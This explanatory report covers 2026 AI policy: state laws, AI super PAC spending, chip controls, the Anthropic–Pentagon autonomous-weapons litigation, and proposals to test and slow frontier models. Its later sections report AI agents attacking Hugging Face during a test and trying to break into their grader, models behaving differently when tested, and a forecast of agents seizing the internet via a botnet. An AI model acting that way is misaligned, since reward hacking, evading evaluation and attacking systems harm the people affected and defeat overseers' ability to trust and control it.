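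### Who caused the state laws?

Anthropic influenced some state laws. It was the only major developer to back SB 53, which resembled its own proposal, and New York and Illinois then copied much of that law. Krishnan's complaint about laws for the whole country being made through one state describes this fairly well.

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state AI regulation is much harder to defend. Wiener began with SB 1047, which Anthropic supported only late and lukewarmly. His later bill, SB 53, also drew on advice from Newsom's experts. Rogelberg notes that legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and that 38 states adopted some measure. Colorado's discrimination law and Minnesota's nudification ban had nothing to do with Anthropic's campaign on frontier safety.

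Sacks also left out the administration's own part in creating demand for state rules. The administration offered no federal rules to replace the state ones it wanted to stop, so people who wanted some protection could turn only to their states.

### Asking for weak rules to avoid strong ones

Other critics suspect the reverse of what Sacks alleged, that AI companies ask for mild rules so that governments won't impose harsh ones. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of capture. The experts were mostly concerned about companies bringing about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. They mentioned agenda-setting most often as the means of influence, in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy. Ten also described capture of academic research, which often depends on the industry for money. An interview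 study of this size can show what informed people suspect, but not how often the companies succeed.

Analysts and former government evaluators raised the same suspicion in the debate over stricter rules. They told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, PBS News, September 2026).

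SB 53 lends considerable support to these critics' argument, since it mostly turned the largest developers' existing promises into law. Such a law would suit a company that wanted to look responsible without taking on much additional burden.

The two theories of capture are hard to reconcile, at least for SB 53. If the law's duties are so light that big developers barely notice them, those duties can't do much to keep small developers out. Someone who thinks the law is a product of capture has better reason to call it too weak than too strict.

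Anthropic's later conduct counts against the theory that it wanted only weak rules. In February 2026 it said it would oppose federal preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic (2026), announcing an earlier donation). By July it had decided that "transparency alone is insufficient". A company that wanted a mild law to settle the matter would have stopped pushing for stronger rules once it had one. But Anthropic still drafts the proposals that would bind it, and legislators with few technical staff may find it easier to edit a company's draft than to write their own.

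### The campaign money

In his speech, Clark had complained that people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool. He named nobody, but the industry's first large election fund, Leading the Future, was then two months old. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. When it was announced in August 2025, the network had about $100 million and called itself "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" (Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). It wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws.

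According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. If capture means companies shaping rules to suit themselves, these donations were a more direct attempt at it than anything in Clark's speech, although the donors would say that light regulation also suits the public.

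A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic barred the use of either donation to influence elections, so the money paid for public education and policy work. This restriction has a limited effect, because the donations let the group put more of its other donors' money into campaigns. Most of its money came from other donors at the end of June, when it had raised more than $80 million and Anthropic had given only its first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Amodei also personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

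The networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan on 23 June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other estimates of the spending for Bores range from about $13 million to $19 million, perhaps because some include smaller groups. Piper noted the day before the vote that the attacks had won Bores support.

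Bores still lost. Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not Leading the Future's candidate, won with 39% of the vote. He told the two AI companies from the podium that he wouldn't be taking his "cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Lasher agreed with much of the AI law that Bores had co-authored. The two sides had spent well over $20 million on the race.

After that, both networks grew cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

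### The results of November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Sataua's account of the closest races includes these:

| Race | Candidate and backer | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R), Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
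| Florida 25th, House | Jared Moskowitz (D), Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th, House | Scott Singer (R), Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st, House | Aaron Flint (R), Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

The industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive general-election race. Annie Andrews used the money against her opponent, Graham, by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

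Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won both chambers, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either network lost, so party explains much of the pattern in those races. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Public First spent over three times as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. Voters' opposition to a data centre also doesn't show that they support testing frontier models, since they may only dislike the noise or the electricity bill.

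The election results are better evidence that this kind of spending achieves little. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) found that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Industry groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for roughly two-thirds of the two industries' total, so the figures are stronger evidence about cryptocurrency spending than about AI spending.

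Both networks also supported many candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on them, which can't have changed who sits in Congress but may make the winners more willing to listen to the group. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

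## Military AI: chip exports to China and autonomous weapons

Amodei sought two limits on military AI. Since January 2025 he has urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China, which would help his company, Anthropic, by holding back its Chinese competitors. In early 2026 he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government punished Anthropic for refusing.

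### The argument for chip controls

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of leading American models at lower cost. Many people concluded that American export controls had failed, but Amodei argued the opposite in an essay published on 29 January. NBC DFW reports that he did not see DeepSeek's staff themselves as "adversaries" but thought the controls were "one of our most powerful tools" for keeping America's lead.

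Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips, and that China could not make enough good ones. If China bought or smuggled them, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he thought China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have the technology, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead might become permanent. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, but it is much easier to smuggle or stockpile tens of thousands than millions.

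In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind it to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up, by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power, while costing American companies sales. The first point is probably true, but the efficiency gains help China less than they seem to. Suppose a Chinese developer with 10,000 chips finds a method that needs only a quarter as many. It can now do work that used to take 40,000. If it publishes the method, as DeepSeek did with much of its work, an American rival with 100,000 chips can do work that used to take 400,000, and the gap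 is still ten to one. The more serious risk is that the controls lead China to build a strong chip industry sooner than it otherwise would.

Nvidia had the most to lose from lower sales. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that these were "tall tales" and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that Chinese customers would buy from Huawei instead. He also told CNN in July that China's military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

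Huang's reply on the military question is weak, because a Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips and give it to the army, which can keep using it whatever the US government does next. His point about Huawei is better, but it depends on how quickly Huawei can make competitive chips in large numbers.

### Three changes of course

In his last week in office, Biden issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries could not buy them. Anthropic supported the rule and Nvidia opposed it. The Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, but kept the older restrictions on China.

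Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within those restrictions. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, which in practice stopped sales, and Nvidia warned investors that this would cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration decided to allow sales again, and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

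On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20 by the export rules' measure. Eight months earlier, the same administration had treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell freely. The payments gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the decision crazy and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

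Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which avoided the need to import them. The most recent change tightened the controls again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent chips overseas at all. If so, Amodei was right that computing power constrains Chinese developers, although a slower release schedule is weak evidence about the balance of military power.

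Amodei called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step, but wanted Congress to go further. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

Chip controls slow down companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which offer cheaper alternatives to Claude. The controls would have given Sacks a better example of a policy that helps Anthropic commercially than the state disclosure laws he complained about in his October 2025 quarrel with the company. Amodei may support them because he fears Chinese military power, because they help his business, or both. But Anthropic says it has also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

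### What makes a weapon fully autonomous

A 2023 Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With a human-controlled drone searching for enemy tanks, the software marks a possible tank on a screen and an operator chooses whether to fire. A supervised drone fires unless someone watching stops it in time. A fully autonomous drone identifies the tank, determines that its instructions allow an attack and fires without anyone approving that strike, though a commander still decides where and when to launch it.

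The directive allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review many new systems. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. It is much harder for software to identify targets on a road full of civilian traffic than over open sea, where almost anything approaching at a missile's speed is a threat.

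Suppose a group of drones scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies each kind correctly 99% of the time. The drones would correctly identify 99 military vehicles, but they would also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles for military ones. If they struck every vehicle they identified as military, half of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles. Operators who checked each target could catch many of these mistakes, but not if they had two seconds for each one and had learned to trust the software.

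### Google's pledge and the contracts of 2025

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It removed both voluntary promises from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier.

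By July 2025 the Pentagon had made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

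The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The Pentagon had worked under these terms without treating them as a security risk, and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

### The breakdown of February 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into all its AI contracts.

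The word "lawful" was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because American law didn't settle either issue. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, and the government can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it in bulk. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On weapons, he argued more narrowly that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone.

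Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, worried that commanders might have to wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

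Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

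Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. Shortly after 5 p.m. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also told his department to make the designation, which it did on 3 March under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

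OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had accepted "safety theater".

Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than its support for chip controls. Anthropic knew about Hegseth's threat when it refused, and it later told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the contract was worth. Many people admired the refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart that weekend, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that to cover the losses.

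### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because different courts review designations under the two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her in March 2026. On 8 April, three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, in an order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

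The final rulings also went opposite ways:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | A 2011 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | A 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Anthropic's restrictions | An open bargaining position, unrelated to sabotage | Grounds to doubt that Claude would work when needed |
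| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government's whole justification came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating with the company. He had written that Anthropic's risk level rose when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered milder measures, which the law requires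 it to do.

The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. But the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin struck down that order and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

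Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focused more on how Anthropic trains Claude than on the contract. Anthropic teaches Claude a set of values, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Together with the dispute over the military operation, this gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

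The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. A supplier that openly builds limits into its product fits more easily under "any person" and "manipulate" than under "an adversary" and "subvert". The government made a similar argument before its loss in California could hurt its case in Washington. In September it told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

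However, the two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Lin's conclusion is more persuasive about Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and reached far beyond military software. The majority in Washington was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which the Pentagon might well have wanted even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist.

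Katsas's concern about trained-in values is legitimate, because a model might refuse a combat order that nobody thought to test. But the refusals on record are weak evidence for it. The one the government cited repeatedly in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the concern supports careful testing of every supplier's model at least as much as it supports excluding one company.

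As of November 2026, the Washington ruling stood and Anthropic's 13 October request for the full appeals court to rehear the case was pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still allows those contractors to use Claude for other business and blocks Trump's order to the rest of the government. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

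### May a supplier refuse?

The government's supporters argue that the elected president, as commander of the armed forces, should decide how the military uses AI, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a vital system and reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Similarly, the Pentagon would presumably not buy a missile if the manufacturer could decide which wars it was used in.

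Anthropic responds that a supplier's refusal is not a veto, because the customer can go elsewhere. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lawfare likewise argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a vendor. Just Security describes the supply-risk designation as a tool tailored to protect the most sensitive military systems, and says Hegseth misused it to settle an ideological dispute over contract terms.

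Both sides accept that Anthropic may decline the work, so they mostly disagree about what the government may do next. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, so ending the contract would have dealt with the problem. The government replied that an ordinary termination would not stop Claude from reaching it through subcontractors, but Lin found nothing about this in Michael's memo, and existing rules provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

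The argument for the government would be stronger if one company had a model far better than the rest, or if every frontier developer imposed the same restrictions, because a handful of executives would then be setting military policy in practice. The argument is also stronger for surveillance than for weapons. A manufacturer knows better than its customer how often its product fails, so Anthropic's warning that Claude can't safely choose targets deserves some deference. But Anthropic has no such expertise about how much the government should know about its citizens.

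The appeals ruling may discourage other suppliers from setting any conditions. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might count.

### Accountability rules and the UN talks

A contract restriction lasts only as long as the contract, and the Pentagon had found another supplier within hours. In June 2026 Amodei proposed laws instead. He was worried that an automated drone army might obey illegal orders that human soldiers would refuse, and allow a government to entrench itself in power. His proposals would:

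- require autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers;
- ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for police work;
- stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis.

For the first of these, he suggested that judges or a legal review panel might control an "off switch", or that developers might train the systems to recognise legitimate authority. A judge could not review individual strikes, because a drone fires in seconds and an enemy may be jamming its communications. The switch could work for a whole fleet, for instance if a president sent drones against protesters. But it would also mean that weapons could stop working during an operation, as Katsas feared, and an enemy would try hard to get control of the switch. Training the weapons to recognise authority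 avoids a single switch but requires more trust in their judgement, which Amodei said Claude lacked.

He accepted that there was a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, giving Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example, and he did not propose banning them abroad. This is consistent with Anthropic telling the Pentagon that it objected to these weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough.

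Many governments want stricter international rules. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The approach with the widest support is a treaty that would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war or that operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate. Campaigners also included killing without meaningful human control among the red lines they suggested in September 2025.

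The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The experts' group had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, and the UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty by the same date. That will not happen, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after twenty countries have accepted it. Even then, it binds only the countries that accept it.

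Amodei doesn't call for such a treaty in his June essay. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would make sure its members produced enough AI-powered drones.

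## The 2026 demands for mandatory testing and slower development

In the essay that set out his rules for drones and surveillance, Amodei also called for the government to be able to block the release of AI models, including Anthropic's own. No frontier developer had asked for this in 2025. Later in 2026, Amodei, Altman and many of their employees asked for ways to slow development itself. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some work voluntarily, but no federal law required it.

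### Testing models like aircraft

Anthropic's experience had made Amodei wary of writing rules too early. He wrote in June that when the company fixed a list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can correct its own list quickly, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute, which was why he had asked only for disclosure in 2025.

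He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026. He thought biological risks and autonomous models might soon follow. Disclosure alone would not keep such a model off the market.

Altman had told the Senate in 2025 that passengers trust an aircraft without testing it themselves. Amodei drew the conclusion that Altman had avoided, and proposed rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airliners:

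- A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.
- Officials could use this power only for those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.
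- The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

This combines mandatory testing with a power to block release, which makes it similar to the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023. The protection against favouritism had practical importance for Anthropic, because less than four months earlier Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

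The comparison with aircraft has weaknesses. Engineers understand how a wing fails in more detail than how a model does, and a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. If developers can choose and pay private testers, the testers may compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Government inspection is supposed to prevent this, but the inspectors would need to understand the tests as well as the testers do.

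The bigger difficulty was when the rules would apply. A month after the essay, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei's June proposal would have let officials keep those models off the market, but the harm came before anyone had tried to sell them. The proposals that followed also covered training and companies' internal use of models.

### From July to September: tools for slowing down

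In July Hassabis called for a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could update tests without a new law each time, but its standards would not bind anyone until a government or the companies made them compulsory.

The same month, employees of the leading laboratories published Pacing the Frontier, the statement that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 1,134 people signed it. The signatories asked only for the means to slow development, so someone could sign without believing that it was time to slow down.

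By 12 September, Amodei had concluded that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

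Decent evidence supports the first reason. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and Google DeepMind attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. The second reason is a forecast, and Amodei gave no calculation to support the timing or the sum.

He also explained why he had thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense. Models then couldn't deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so studying them to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these faults, and researchers can use extra time to study them. He thought using another year or two well could greatly reduce the risk. The letter's signatories could reply that governments might have used those years to prepare the institutions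 Amodei was now asking for.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. An embedded evaluator can watch a training run as it happens and choose what to examine. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, focused on that admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), since a long report can still be incomplete.

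Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. The precedent is mixed, because supervisors worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. His evaluators would also have less power than bank supervisors. They could report incidents and check whether the company kept its commitments, but they couldn't stop a training run.

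### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would close the gap in the June proposal, which concentrated on release.

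The speed limit is a fixed waiting period after a company finishes a frontier model, during which it could not use that model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

An example shows how much the number matters. Suppose that building the next model takes 120 days of research with the existing model's help, and that a newly finished model would double the speed of the work. With no wait, the successor is ready in 60 days. During a wait the researchers carry on at the old speed, so each day of waiting costs half a day:

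| Wait | Time to build the successor | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | – |
| 14 days | 67 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 45 days |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's rule delays the company by a week. The wait also gives evaluators time to examine the model before it starts changing the company's research. The rule would be hard to enforce. A model that fixes a fault in training software is arguably improving the next model, and a company could start the waiting period early by declaring training finished a few days before it was. Enforcement would therefore depend on the embedded evaluators reading the logs.

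Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic can reverse all of these concessions, which are larger than the 14-day rule.

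### Limits measured by perplexity

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that they wanted both to build AI and to limit it because they believed it should empower people and leave them in control. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

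They did suggest a unit of measurement. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Suppose a model reads the start of a line of code and has to predict the next three fragments. It gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

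Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. A lower loss means a stronger model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1, but the advantage compounds with every fragment. Over a passage of 100 fragments, the stronger model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher.

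Rules based on perplexity would have one clear advantage over the computing thresholds in existing laws. A developer that finds a method needing half as much computation can train an equally strong model and stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the model's perplexity will still reflect its strength. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who made a similar point.

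Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. Mowshowitz noted that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have restrained very little of what OpenAI released before 2026.

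Loss is also easy to manipulate. Each laboratory tests its models on its own private code, so a company close to the limit could make its model look weaker by picking messier code. It could also raise the average loss by cutting the same text into fewer fragments. A total loss of 90 over a passage averages 0.75 with 120 fragments and 0.90 with 100. Measuring loss per character would fix the fragment problem, but companies could still pick messier code.

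Kaplan's third and probably most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted, as the boat in Clark's story did, and as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to break into the system that graded them.

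Pachocki had suggested using loss together with other measurements, so these objections are weaker against his full proposal than against a limit on loss alone. Kaplan also wanted evaluators inside the laboratories to check the figures. OpenAI's two essays had not named an outside checker.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

In the table, two companies can each slow down or race. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to company A, and the second is its value to company B. The numbers are invented and reflect both danger and profit.

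| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
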